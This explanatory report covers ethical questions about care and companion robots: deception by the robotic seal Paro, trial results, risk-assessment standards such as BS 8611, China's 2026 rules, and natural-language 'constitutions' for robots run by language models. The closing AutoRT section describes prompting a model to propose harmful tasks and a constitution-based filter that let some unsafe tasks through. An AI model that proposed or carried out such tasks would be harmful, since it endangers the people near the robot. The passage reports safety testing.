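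They support this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that comfort from a false belief isn't a real benefit and can even harm people, since someone who is wrong about the world is less able to get what she wants from it. They add that deceiving a person for her own good treats her as an object to manipulate. Sparrow's later paper *Robots in aged care* (2015) again puts the objective parts of welfare ahead of happiness.

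Nozick's machine is an imperfect comparison because its user gives up a real life, whereas a resident who holds Paro for a quarter of an hour may give up only time she would have spent looking at the wall. The false belief would do more obvious harm if she acted on it, for example by refusing to go out with her daughter because she thought the seal would be lonely.

Sparrow and Sparrow also allow, in a footnote, that people might enjoy a robot without being deluded about it. They compare this to an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. Their objection to deception therefore depends on what the resident believes.

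Their other main argument, which doesn't depend on deception, is that robots could leave residents with less human contact. They expected managers to use robots to employ fewer people, whatever the designers intended, because staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Residents often get much of their human contact from the people who wash them or clean their rooms, so on this argument a robot vacuum cleaner could do more harm than Paro, even though it deceives nobody.

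### Six concerns about robots in elder care

Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed six concerns in *Granny and the robots* (2012): less human contact; a feeling of being treated as an object without control; loss of privacy; loss of liberty; deception and infantilisation; and the question of when older people should control robots themselves. The Sharkeys were more hopeful than the Sparrows. They thought robots could improve older people's lives if introduced with foresight and careful guidelines.

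Privacy and liberty matter most for robots that monitor people. A man with Alzheimer's disease may forget that a robot is recording him, and the Sharkeys ask whether his children should be able to consent for him. They also fear that letting a robot restrain a woman who tries to climb on a chair could be a first step towards "authoritarian robotics". Companion robots can also monitor people. At a retirement home in Osaka, robot teddy bears timed residents' answers to spoken questions and could alert staff to unexpected changes.

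The Sharkeys give an example in which a robot might have given a patient more control. A man in hospital asked for a urine bottle for an hour and a half, and when his wife complained, a nurse told her not to worry because they would have changed the sheets. Human staff had treated him as an object, and a robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he called it would have spared him this.

Infantilisation means treating an adult like a child, and it can occur without deception. A retired judge who knows that Paro is a machine may still feel insulted when someone puts a cuddly toy in his lap.

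### Three kinds of deception, and whether it needs intent

The philosopher John Danaher thinks critics of deceptive robots run several things together. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of deception:

- *External state deception* misleads someone about the world outside the robot. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots, and deceit* asks how a care robot should respond to a person who wants to know when her long-dead parents are coming to visit. If it answered "on Sunday", that would be external state deception.
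- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has an inner state or ability that it lacks. Paro's wriggling when someone strokes it may suggest affection.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot does have. One example is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera goes on recording her.

Danaher considers the third kind the most serious and calls it a form of betrayal. He thinks the second usually isn't deception, because he accepts *ethical behaviourism*. This is roughly the view that outward behaviour is our only evidence of anyone's inner states, so it should be enough for deciding how to treat a robot.

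This seems a weak defence of Paro. Paro never eats, grows or crawls away, so a person who kept watching its behaviour would soon have plenty of evidence that it isn't an animal. Someone with severe dementia may be unable to remember that evidence or put it together, so a behaviourist could still say that Paro misleads her.

Danaher also reports a different defence by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that emotional cues trigger an immediate response without any false belief. Sparrow and Sparrow partly anticipated this argument, because they count unconscious reactions to a robot as delusions. But if an unconscious reaction is enough to make someone deluded, people who cry at a puppet show are deluded too, and few would call that a moral problem.

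Writers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Santa Clara University's article uses a standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief. By that definition, a nurse who says "this is a robot" as she hands over Paro deceives nobody, even if the resident forgets it a minute later. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue for focusing instead on the person deceived, since people and animals can acquire false beliefs without anyone intending it. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. Danaher also drops the requirement of intent, partly because a robot may mislead people about whether it has intentions.

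The two definitions lead to different objections. If deception is wrong because it manipulates people, intent matters, and the nurse has done nothing wrong. If it is wrong because of its effects, her intentions don't excuse the result, but critics have to show that the false belief does harm. The Sharkeys' *Granny and the robots* praises a smart home that is a good test of both objections. When a man with dementia went near his front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. He may have thought she was in the flat. The family and the engineers probably meant only to use a voice he trusted, and he slept better after they installed the system.

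The definition based on effects is more useful to a designer, because she can ask residents what they think Paro is. A review of the company's intentions would not reveal a false belief that nobody intended.

### Fictions and white lies

*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) describes the illusions that machines create in terms of stage magic and performance. If Paro is a kind of performance, a resident can enjoy playing along with it, as many adults do with puppets they know to be unreal, and nobody has to correct her.

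But a magician's audience chooses to come and leaves knowing that it saw a trick. Someone with mild dementia may likewise agree to a robot's illusion and recognize it as one, but someone with severe dementia may not, and she can't easily tell a researcher whether she does.

Another reply is that caregivers already deceive people with dementia. They often have to use misdirection or white lies, according to *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023). If a nurse may tell a frightened man that his late wife is out shopping, it is hard to see why she may not give him Paro, the robotic seal. However, the nurse chooses her lie for one man at one moment and can drop it if it upsets him, whereas a manufacturer decides how Paro will behave with everyone. The justification in both cases is that the deception relieves distress, and researchers can test whether Paro does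 that.

### Paro compared with the same toy switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports what was then the largest trial of Paro, with 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. All had dementia, and in many it was severe. Average scores in the trial's three groups ranged from 6.5 to 8.3 on a 30-point test of mental ability. The team randomised whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's treatment. One group of 138 residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. A second group of 140 had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were disabled, and the other 137 residents received usual care.

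An assistant handed over the robot or toy, left the resident alone with it and came back to collect it. Researchers coded videos of the residents for signs of interest, mood and agitation. Care staff also rated agitation on a standard questionnaire. The table gives the results for the ten weeks as effect sizes, which express a difference between groups in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues treated 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium, and "none" here means no statistically significant difference:

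| Outcome | Paro against switched-off Paro | Paro against usual care | Switched-off Paro against usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at it | 0.61 more | No object to look at | No object to look at |
| Talking to it | 0.29 more | No object to talk to | No object to talk to |
| Pleasure | None | 0.20 more | None |
| Neutral expression | None | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | None | 0.12 less | None |
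| Agitation rated by staff | None | None | None |

Paro clearly held residents' attention better than the toy did, but it was not significantly better for mood or agitation. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home with little money could use a soft toy instead.

Paro may still be better than the toy. Its estimated advantage over the toy in pleasure was 0.79 on the researchers' scale, about 70% of its advantage over usual care (1.12), but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The benefits over usual care are also uncertain. The team made 25 comparisons like those in the table, and about one would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if neither Paro nor the toy had any effect. Only the result for looking is clearly strong enough to remain significant after a strict correction for this.

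The measurements also had problems. Many staff didn't complete the questionnaire, and the results list score changes for only 209 residents. Each assistant who coded videos worked on only one group, so a stricter coder could have made that group's treatment look less effective, although the coders agreed closely when the team checked them.

Much of the effect was novelty. In a separate analysis of individual weeks, Paro's advantage over usual care in pleasure fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10. Five weeks after the sessions ended, almost none of the advantage remained. The Sharkeys quote a similar account from a Japanese care home, where residents liked another companion robot, the ifbot, for about a month. The director remarked that "stuffed animals are more popular".

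Paro also made a few residents angrier than usual care did in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, some were annoyed that it had interrupted them or that other residents kept handling it, and some were angry when the assistant took it away, but they were not angry at the robot itself.

Other studies partly agree. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a smaller study of 30 residents over 18 months, in which they talked more to Paro than to a stuffed lion. A newer trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, assigned six group homes to use Paro either once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 participants, more frequent use significantly reduced caregivers' reported burden. The residents' symptoms also improved more, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.068). Every home used Paro, so the trial can't show whether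 a cheaper toy would have done as well. The clearest benefit was to caregivers, which is relevant to the Sharkeys' question of whether care robots serve older people or reduce other people's work.

### Moral claims that the trials can test

The trials are most relevant to the claim that Paro relieves distress. They suggest that it helps a little, mostly while it is new. Anyone who justifies deceiving residents by the comfort Paro brings is therefore relying on a fairly small benefit.

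The switched-off toy also provides some evidence about the Sparrows' argument. Switching Paro off removes the movements and sounds that are supposed to fool people. If residents' comfort depended on those, the toy should have done much worse on mood than the working robot, and the trial didn't show that it did. This isn't conclusive, because a resident might think a motionless seal was asleep, and the team didn't measure what residents believed.

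*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* also reports that residents with less cognitive impairment and agitation gained more from Paro. If the benefit came mainly from believing that Paro is alive, one might expect people with severe impairment to gain more, because they should be easier to fool. But people with less impairment may just be better able to play with anything. A future trial could help settle this by asking residents who are able to answer if they think Paro is alive, and comparing the benefit for those who do and those who don't.

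No trial can show whether comfort from a false belief counts as a real benefit. Even if the effect on pleasure had been 2.0 instead of 0.2, Sparrow and Sparrow could reply that the residents were very happy but no better off. These trials also didn't test the prediction that managers will replace staff with robots. To do that, researchers would have to follow staffing levels for years in homes that bought robots and homes that didn't. Moyle and colleagues advise against replacing staff and recommend Paro for times when staff are busy anyway.

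Sparrow and Sparrow propose to settle the use of care robots by asking older people through a *deliberative poll*, in which a representative group questions experts from both sides at length before voting. They insist that the alternatives include more human care, since almost anyone would prefer a robot to nobody. They doubt that such a group would approve most of the proposed uses. Bradwell, Jones and colleagues note that little research has directly assessed how many of the people concerned share the philosophers' worries about deceit and infantilisation. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, draw on the views of older people and their carers and describe tensions between them, for example over using a robot to monitor someone.

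A poll that requires days of discussion would be hardest to use with the people most likely to be deceived, because someone with severe dementia can't take part. A healthy 70-year-old could say in advance whether she would want Paro if she developed dementia, but her reaction to the robot at 85 might contradict that choice.

### Designing a lifting robot around care

In value-sensitive design, designers consider from the start how a technology will affect human values such as welfare, privacy and autonomy. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted this method to care robots. In her version, designers study one care task in its setting, including who takes part and what kind of robot might help. They then ask how the task expresses four elements of good care, which she takes from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence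 in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care.

*Granny and the robots* describes two machines that could help lift someone out of bed. Riba is a Japanese robot with a teddy bear's face that can carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. HAL is a powered suit that detects nerve signals and multiplies the wearer's strength. The Sharkeys discuss HAL as a suit for frail people, but a nurse could also wear one to lift somebody else.

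A dependability engineer might find that both machines can do 10,000 lifts without dropping anyone, which covers much of competence. They differ more on the other elements. If Riba works alone, nobody may notice that a woman winces when it touches her left hip. A nurse in a powered suit can notice, stop and ask about it, and she remains responsible for the lift. The suit therefore does better on Van Wynsberghe's questions, even if the two machines are equally reliable.

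Whether the suit improves care also depends on the home. If a nurse can lift residents twice as fast, the home may assign that nurse twice as many. Sparrow and Sparrow considered robots acceptable for lifting only if the home didn't reduce its staff or the hours spent on care. Meeting that condition depends on the home's budget, which no robot designer controls. An inspector could use the staff rota to check whether the home meets the condition.

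A nurse's presence isn't always better for the patient, either. The man who waited for the urine bottle might have preferred a machine, and the Sharkeys think some people would choose a robot to help them use the toilet or bathe. Van Wynsberghe's method should lead designers to find out what patients prefer before building anything, but if attentiveness requires a nurse in the room and the patient wants to be alone, somebody still has to decide which should take priority.

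### China's guidelines and its plan for a binding standard

In late 2026, two Chinese ministries addressed emotional dependence on robots within three days of each other. On 30 November, the science ministry published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the guidelines require robots to be visibly marked as robots, and require developers to protect older people and other vulnerable groups from excessive dependence and emotional manipulation. Developers of companion robots must assess how hard it will be for users to stop using the robot, and give them a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise the software for longer use or stronger attachment.

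On 2 December, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on. The standard would also limit emotional companionship, forbid robots from encouraging users to become dependent on them, and let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

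None of this second set of rules is law. The ministry asked for comments until 9 December on whether to start drafting the standard, and the drafters would then have 18 months, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), a Bosnian news report. The standard is one of nine in the plan. Its main drafters include the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, which know what is technically possible but also sell robots. The science ministry's guidelines are already published, but N1 notes that they are not a mandatory product standard.

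The proposed standard wouldn't cover Paro, which isn't a humanoid. The guidelines might cover it, but Paro arguably complies with their ban on imitating human identities because it imitates a seal. Identifying Paro as a robot would also help only people who can understand and remember that. A resident with severe dementia could read "I am a robot" on Paro's collar every morning and still believe later that day that it is alive.

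The off switch has a similar weakness, because the people most attached to a robot are the least likely to press the switch. A nurse could press it for them, but some residents in Queensland became angry when an assistant took Paro away. On the other hand, a Paro with its emotional mode off would be much like the toy in the trial, and residents might not miss much.

An engineer could easily test whether a robot always identifies itself and whether one touch turns off its emotional mode. She could also inspect the software for a goal of maximising use. But a company could comply with a ban on that goal by programming the robot to maximise smiles, and still produce a robot that people find very hard to put down. To test the limit on dependence itself, she would need to know how much dependence is too much, and people may disagree about that. If a widow asks for her robot every morning and is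 miserable while it is being repaired, an inspector may record a violation, while her daughter may be glad that her mother has something to look forward to.

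## Assessing ethical hazards alongside physical ones

Safety engineers can't remove every danger from a machine, so they use risk assessment to decide which to reduce and which to accept. The British standards body BSI has extended this method to harms such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy. Its guide, BS 8611, treats a child's or a widow's dependence on a robot as a hazard to assess, much as an engineer would assess a hot surface. A revised edition replaced the first, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), in March 2023.

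### How engineers assess a physical hazard

The general method comes from ISO 12100, a machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For example, an engineer assessing a robot arm that lifts car doors in a factory first lists the hazards, such as the arm hitting a technician. She then estimates how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often people come near the arm, how often it might move unexpectedly and whether they could get out of its way. If the risk is too high, she tries to remove it by changing the design, for instance by using a slower arm. If that isn't enough, she adds protection such as a fence, and she relies on warnings only for the remaining risk. Then she assesses the arm again, because the fence may have created a gap where someone could get trapped.

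Other standards apply the method to particular kinds of robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Its first part deals with the robot alone, and its second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), with the complete installation. The earlier edition generally required every safety-related control function to meet performance level d, a reliability level that allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the new edition gives a default level for each function, and designers can either use it or determine the level through a comprehensive risk assessment.

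ISO 10218 doesn't apply to healthcare robots, consumer products or service robots that the public can reach, according to the scope of its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025). Many of these come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, carry people or help them move, but not toys or medical robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that the standard's hazards include wrong decisions by the robot and people failing to notice the robot, but no ethical hazards. A second edition of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting final approval in June 2026.

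Neither standard was written for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, as two-legged humanoids do. Cutting the power makes most robots safer, but it makes a humanoid fall over, possibly onto somebody. ISO approved work on a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade association A3, said that over 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and hoped to publish it around May 2028. By June 2026 they had a committee draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover humanoids in homes.

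### Harm, hazard and risk in BS 8611

*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes BS 8611 as almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

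BS 8611's definition of risk is slightly odd. Engineers normally define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but BS 8611 makes risk a probability and attaches severity to the exposure instead. Taken literally, this would rate a robot that will probably bore a child as riskier than one with a small chance of leaving her afraid of the dark for years. Designers presumably interpret it in the usual way.

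The definition of harm matters more because it is about well-being. If the hospital's delivery robots film a patient who never finds out, and nobody misuses the footage, she may be no worse off. A deontologist would say that the hospital has still wronged her. BS 8611 lists infringement of privacy as a hazard, so a designer who worked through the list would have to consider the filming, which is an improvement on a failure log with no entry for it. But unless the well-being of society includes respect for the patient's rights, the definition doesn't explain what is wrong with filming her.

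The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. A table gives the risk from each hazard, ways to reduce it and ways to check the result. One example, quoted in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), is a robot that trusts the wrong person and so comes under "malign or inadequate human control". The suggested checks are software verification and expert guidance. Other hazards are checked by asking users, by legal, economic or social assessment, or by compliance tests.

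Designers should follow the same order as for physical hazards, starting with "inherently ethical design", then adding safeguards and finally giving users information. They should make ethical risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety law that means, roughly, reducing a risk until any further reduction would take far more money or effort than it is worth. In general, a robot should also pose no greater ethical risk than a person doing the same job. This comparison works best when the robot and the person can do the same kind of harm. It works less well for a robot babysitter that sends recordings of the children to a company's server, because a human babysitter might gossip about the family but doesn't send out recordings.

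For the 2023 edition of BS 8611, BSI (2023) updated the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation. BSI warned in its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, that the suggested mitigations might not be enough in every scenario.

### An imaginary teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle demonstrated ethical risk assessment on RoboTed, a fictional robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings and crawls. It sends speech to a chatbot on the internet. Parents can also use it as a child minder, to watch, listen to and speak to the child remotely.

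They found thirteen hazards, and the table lists six, starting with the two physical ones. They didn't set out who is at risk or how to check each mitigation, so the entries in those two columns are this report's suggestions.

| Hazard | Who is at risk | Level | Mitigation | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The battery overheats | Anyone in the house | Medium | Avoid lithium-ion batteries | Charge faulty batteries in a laboratory and measure their temperature |
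| Someone trips over the bear | Mostly adults | Medium | Make a sound when crawling | Count how often people in a test room fail to notice it |
| The child plays obsessively | The child and her family | Medium | Have the bear "need to sleep" | Compare playing times with and without this function |
| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | The child | Medium | Avoid phrases that suggest feelings | Search transcripts for such phrases, and ask children what they believe |
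| The child can't tell when her parents are listening | The child | High | Notify her, and use the parents' own voices | Ask children whether anyone is listening |
| Parents rely on the bear to mind the child | The child | High | Remove the child-minding function | Confirm that it is gone |

The risk that a child will play obsessively with a robot teddy bear is harder to assess than the risk that its battery will overheat. An engineer can charge a thousand batteries, damage some of them on purpose and count how many overheat. Doctors can grade the burns, and everyone agrees that burns are bad for children. To estimate the likelihood of obsessive play, the engineer would first have to decide when play becomes obsessive, then follow children for months. Three hours a day with the bear might mean that one child is neglecting her family and that another has nobody else to play with.

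Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much, and that the risk of psychological harm may vary between cultures. They advise design teams to consult a wide range of users rather than rely on their own judgement, and to have psychologists or social scientists help interpret their answers. This should produce better estimates, but not necessarily agreement about severity, since one parent may be horrified that her daughter thinks her robot bear loves her and another may find it sweet.

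Eight of the thirteen hazards are rated Medium, ranging from a battery fire to the bear ending up in landfill. Winfield and Winkle introduce the levels as estimates of likelihood but label them as levels of risk. If they are only likelihoods, the table doesn't show that a fire is worse than a stumble. If they include severity, the paper doesn't explain how. An engineer could replace the ratings for physical hazards with measured failure rates and injury scales, but she has no similar measures for the others.

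The mitigations can also conflict. A bear that "needs to sleep" limits playing time by suggesting that it gets tired, which is a small deception of the kind that the mitigation in the next row is meant to prevent. Saying "playtime is over" would avoid the deception, though a four-year-old might accept it less readily. Like the fence that traps a technician, a mitigation for an ethical hazard can create a new hazard, so an assessor has to go through the whole list again after each change.

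The most drastic recommendation is to remove the child-minding function, which corresponds to designing a hazard out. This would prevent parents from leaving a child alone with a toy, but a parent in the next room could no longer use the bear to hear the child choking. Winfield and Winkle thought the risk too great to keep the function. Their judgement, which may well be right, is as much about parents as about the robot.

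### A toy on the market, and people who don't use it

*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to Purrble, a furry toy already on sale that is meant to help children manage their emotions. Its vibrating "heartbeat" races to simulate anxiety and slows when a child strokes the toy, in the hope that the child calms down too. A counter controls the heartbeat. For instance, a touch on the back adds one point, and turning the toy upside down subtracts 20.

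The toy Purrble doesn't connect to the internet or store data, so Winfield and colleagues found no privacy or security risks. Most of the hazards they did find were psychological, and some affect people who never touch the toy. For example, Purrble could disturb the relationship between siblings, which might lead to bullying. It could also become a sign to classmates that its owner has mental health problems.

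Physical hazards can also hurt bystanders, but an engineer can usually identify those at risk by working out what the robot can reach. The robot's reach doesn't limit harms such as a sibling's jealousy, or a nanny's loss of work because parents bought a robot. Under BS 8611, designers should identify the groups of people and animals that a robot is likely to affect. They can probably list most of these groups, but estimating the risk to them is much harder. Winfield and colleagues rated the risk of disturbed relationships "L/M/H" (low, medium or high) because it depends on the family, which is honest but gives a designer nothing to act on.

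They also suggest limiting a child's time with Purrble so that she doesn't become dependent on it. But the harm they associate with dependency is that she gets more anxious when the toy isn't available, and a time limit makes it unavailable more often. A trial could test whether the limit helps, which would depend on how it worked.

Winfield and colleagues' table for Purrble has no row for deception, although deception was one of RoboTed's hazards and Purrble works by seeming anxious. Perhaps they thought that children were only pretending. Two of Winfield's co-authors, Petr Slovák and Nikki Theofanopoulou, had published the research behind the toy, so a team with no connection to it might have made a different list. Winfield and colleagues accept that the process is subjective and can miss hazards. They credit their team's range of disciplines with exposing some hazards that BS 8611 alone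 would not have revealed.

### Principles, transparency levels and black boxes

BS 8611 draws on five principles of robotics that a group convened by two British research councils wrote in 2010. The group addressed the principles to people rather than to robots, unlike Asimov:

- Robots are tools, and nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
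- Robots are products and should be safe and secure.
- Designers should not use an illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The fourth principle bans only exploitative deception. A robot bear that acts sleepy at bedtime probably complies with it, while one that acts heartbroken until a parent renews its subscription does not. Many cases will fall between these two, and somebody has to decide which count as exploitation.

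IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, makes one ethical property, transparency, easier to measure. It has scales from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, accident investigators and lawyers. On the scale for users, a robot can reach level 1 with clear documentation. At level 3 a user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can check which level a robot reaches, but the standard doesn't set the level a particular robot needs. A designer could choose that level from an ethical risk assessment, but the choice would then depend on the same High and Medium ratings.

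Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an *ethical black box*. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would log what the robot sensed and did, giving accident investigators the records they need. Winfield and Winkle rated the lack of one in RoboTed as a High risk. They recommended fitting the bear with a secure recorder that keeps only the last few hours of data.

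A few hours of recorded data would be enough to investigate a fall or a fire. But if a child had gradually stopped talking to her family, the record would show only the last afternoon. Keeping months of data would help with that case, but it would make the privacy hazard worse, because someone could steal the toy with months of the child's private conversations stored in it.

None of these tools covers who benefits from a risk and who bears it. Zoe Porter, a philosopher at the University of York, and her colleagues address this with *ethics assurance cases*. Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Porter and her colleagues extend the argument to the claim that using the system is ethically acceptable. To support that claim, a developer must show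 what good the system does, that it avoids unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy, and that its benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed among the people affected.

RoboTed's child minder benefits parents by letting them listen in, but the child loses her privacy. Stronger encryption would reduce the risk from hackers, though the parents could still listen. In an assurance case, the manufacturer would have to state why this exchange is fair, for instance because the child is too young to be alone. A critic could then ask whether that is still true when she is eleven. The method does not, however, provide a measure of fairness.

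### Box-ticking and evidence of use

A common objection to ethical risk assessments is that they become box-ticking. A team designs its product, fills in the table afterwards, writes "Medium" in most of the rows and changes nothing that would cost money. Incentives make this worse for ethical hazards than for physical ones, because an ethical hazard can help sell the product. Many toys sell because children can't put them down, while the risk of a battery fire attracts hardly any buyers. Winfield and colleagues concede that applying every mitigation might make a product harder to sell, and they leave open whether companies could still earn an adequate return.

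This objection also applies to safety assessments, which some companies fill in carelessly too, and engineers respond by having somebody independent check them. A weaker reply is that a good assessment changes the design. RoboTed's led to the removal of a whole function, but RoboTed is hypothetical, so no company lost sales by removing it. The assessment of Purrble recommended washable fur and a battery indicator, but the paper doesn't report that the manufacturer adopted them.

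BS 8611 is guidance, and companies cannot advertise that they comply with it. This prevents them from using it for publicity, but it also removes the usual reason for following a standard. Franklin observed that standards aren't law, but that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification. Nobody can ask for certification to BS 8611, whereas China's proposed ethics standard for humanoids would be mandatory.

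There is little evidence that companies use BS 8611. Winfield and colleagues believed that their 2022 paper was the first to apply ethical risk assessment to a commercial smart robot toy, six years after the standard came out. They also mention a quality mark for responsible robots, then being piloted. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) still describes the 2016 edition, two years after BSI replaced it. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions. Companies may be using BS 8611 privately, since they have no reason to announce it.

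### What European law adds

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. Manufacturers of robots that count as machinery will still have to assess the risks, reduce them and document what they did. The Regulation adds requirements for newer technology. Manufacturers must protect safety-related controls against corruption, and a machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and space. Software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded and to remain available for a year. An independent body must assess certain safety components that use machine learning.

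Companies usually follow European standards to show that they meet such requirements. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, already lists the Regulation as legislation related to the European draft of ISO 13482.

Most of this is about physical safety, with two partial exceptions. Manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Where relevant, they must also design machines with evolving behaviour to tell operators, in a form they can understand, what the machine is going to do and why. Both requirements overlap with BS 8611 and IEEE 7001, but the Regulation treats them as health and safety matters and doesn't cover deception, emotional dependence or lost jobs. The maker of the hospital's delivery robots would have to consider whether a robot coming silently round a corner frightens a patient on a trolley, but data-protection law governs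 whether the robot may film her.

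## Written rules for robots directed by language models

A team assessing a robot teddy bear can list its hazards because the bear does only a few things, but no team can list every hazard of a robot that accepts any request in ordinary language. Google DeepMind and other companies now build such robots around *language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, or *vision-language models*, which also take in images. Some developers try to limit what these robots do by writing rules in plain English for the model to read.

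### From a request to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system with two models, a planner and a controller. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can check the weather forecast, decide that a rain jacket is needed and send the controller an instruction to pack it. The controller turns that instruction and the camera images into movements of the arm and gripper. The planner checks whether the step has succeeded before it sends the next instruction.

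An engineer could look up every prohibition in Arkin's governor, and Dennis and colleagues could check their engine exhaustively. In a robot directed by a language model, the norms are text that the model reads with each request, or examples that developers use to train it. A nurse can read the text and suggest a change, which she could hardly do with a formula. But the model interprets the text again for each request, and nobody can check every possible request in advance.

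### The first robot constitution

Google DeepMind wrote its first *robot constitution* for a project that collected training data in four office buildings (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, *AutoRT*, 2024). The constitution is a list of natural-language rules for the model that directs a robot. Each robot drove up to a table or counter and took a picture. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model, given the constitution, proposed tasks. A language model also given the constitution then assigned each task to a human operator with a remote control or to one of two automatic programs, or rejected it and gave a reason, such as the number of the rule the task broke.

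The constitution has nine rules. Three adapt Asimov's laws, three forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and two describe the robot's limits (one arm, and nothing heavier than a book). The last requires the robot to follow a human command if there is one. Ahn and colleagues removed Asimov's duty to prevent harm through inaction, on which Winfield had built his robot, partly because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to endanger the robots with a request than the robots were to endanger people.

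Taken literally, the ban on tasks involving living things rules out watering a plant, but one of the worked examples accompanying the rules shows watering the plants as an accepted task. The model can presumably apply the ban only to people and animals, as intended, but an inspector who read only the rules would misunderstand what the robot does.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of those and let 14 through, but human operators caught all of these before a robot could act on them. The filter also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks.

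The filter did better against obvious threats. The team put toy animals, sharp objects and people in front of the robot and prompted the model to suggest nasty tasks, such as poking someone with a pen. The filter caught 34 of 36 unsafe suggestions with the constitution and only 4 without it. When the model making the suggestions was also given the constitution, the filter caught only two-thirds of the remaining unsafe ones, which were probably harder to recognise. (The paper prints this as 26 of 39, but there were only 15 unsafe suggestions, so the filter must have caught 10.)

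### Generating and amending the rules

A team of engineers can't think of every way to misuse a kitchen. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, therefore had models write the rules, as they explain in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The process goes like this:

1. Start with an ordinary picture from a video of a home or office.
2. Have a vision-language model suggest a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table, and have an image generator make it.
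3. Have the vision-language model imagine several situations for the new picture and write good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the table.
4. Have it write rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. Merge the rules into a constitution, adding each one only if it is new and doesn't conflict with the others.

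In another process, a model amends the rules by generating a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to cover that case and repeating this until it finds no more such cases. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save her life, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

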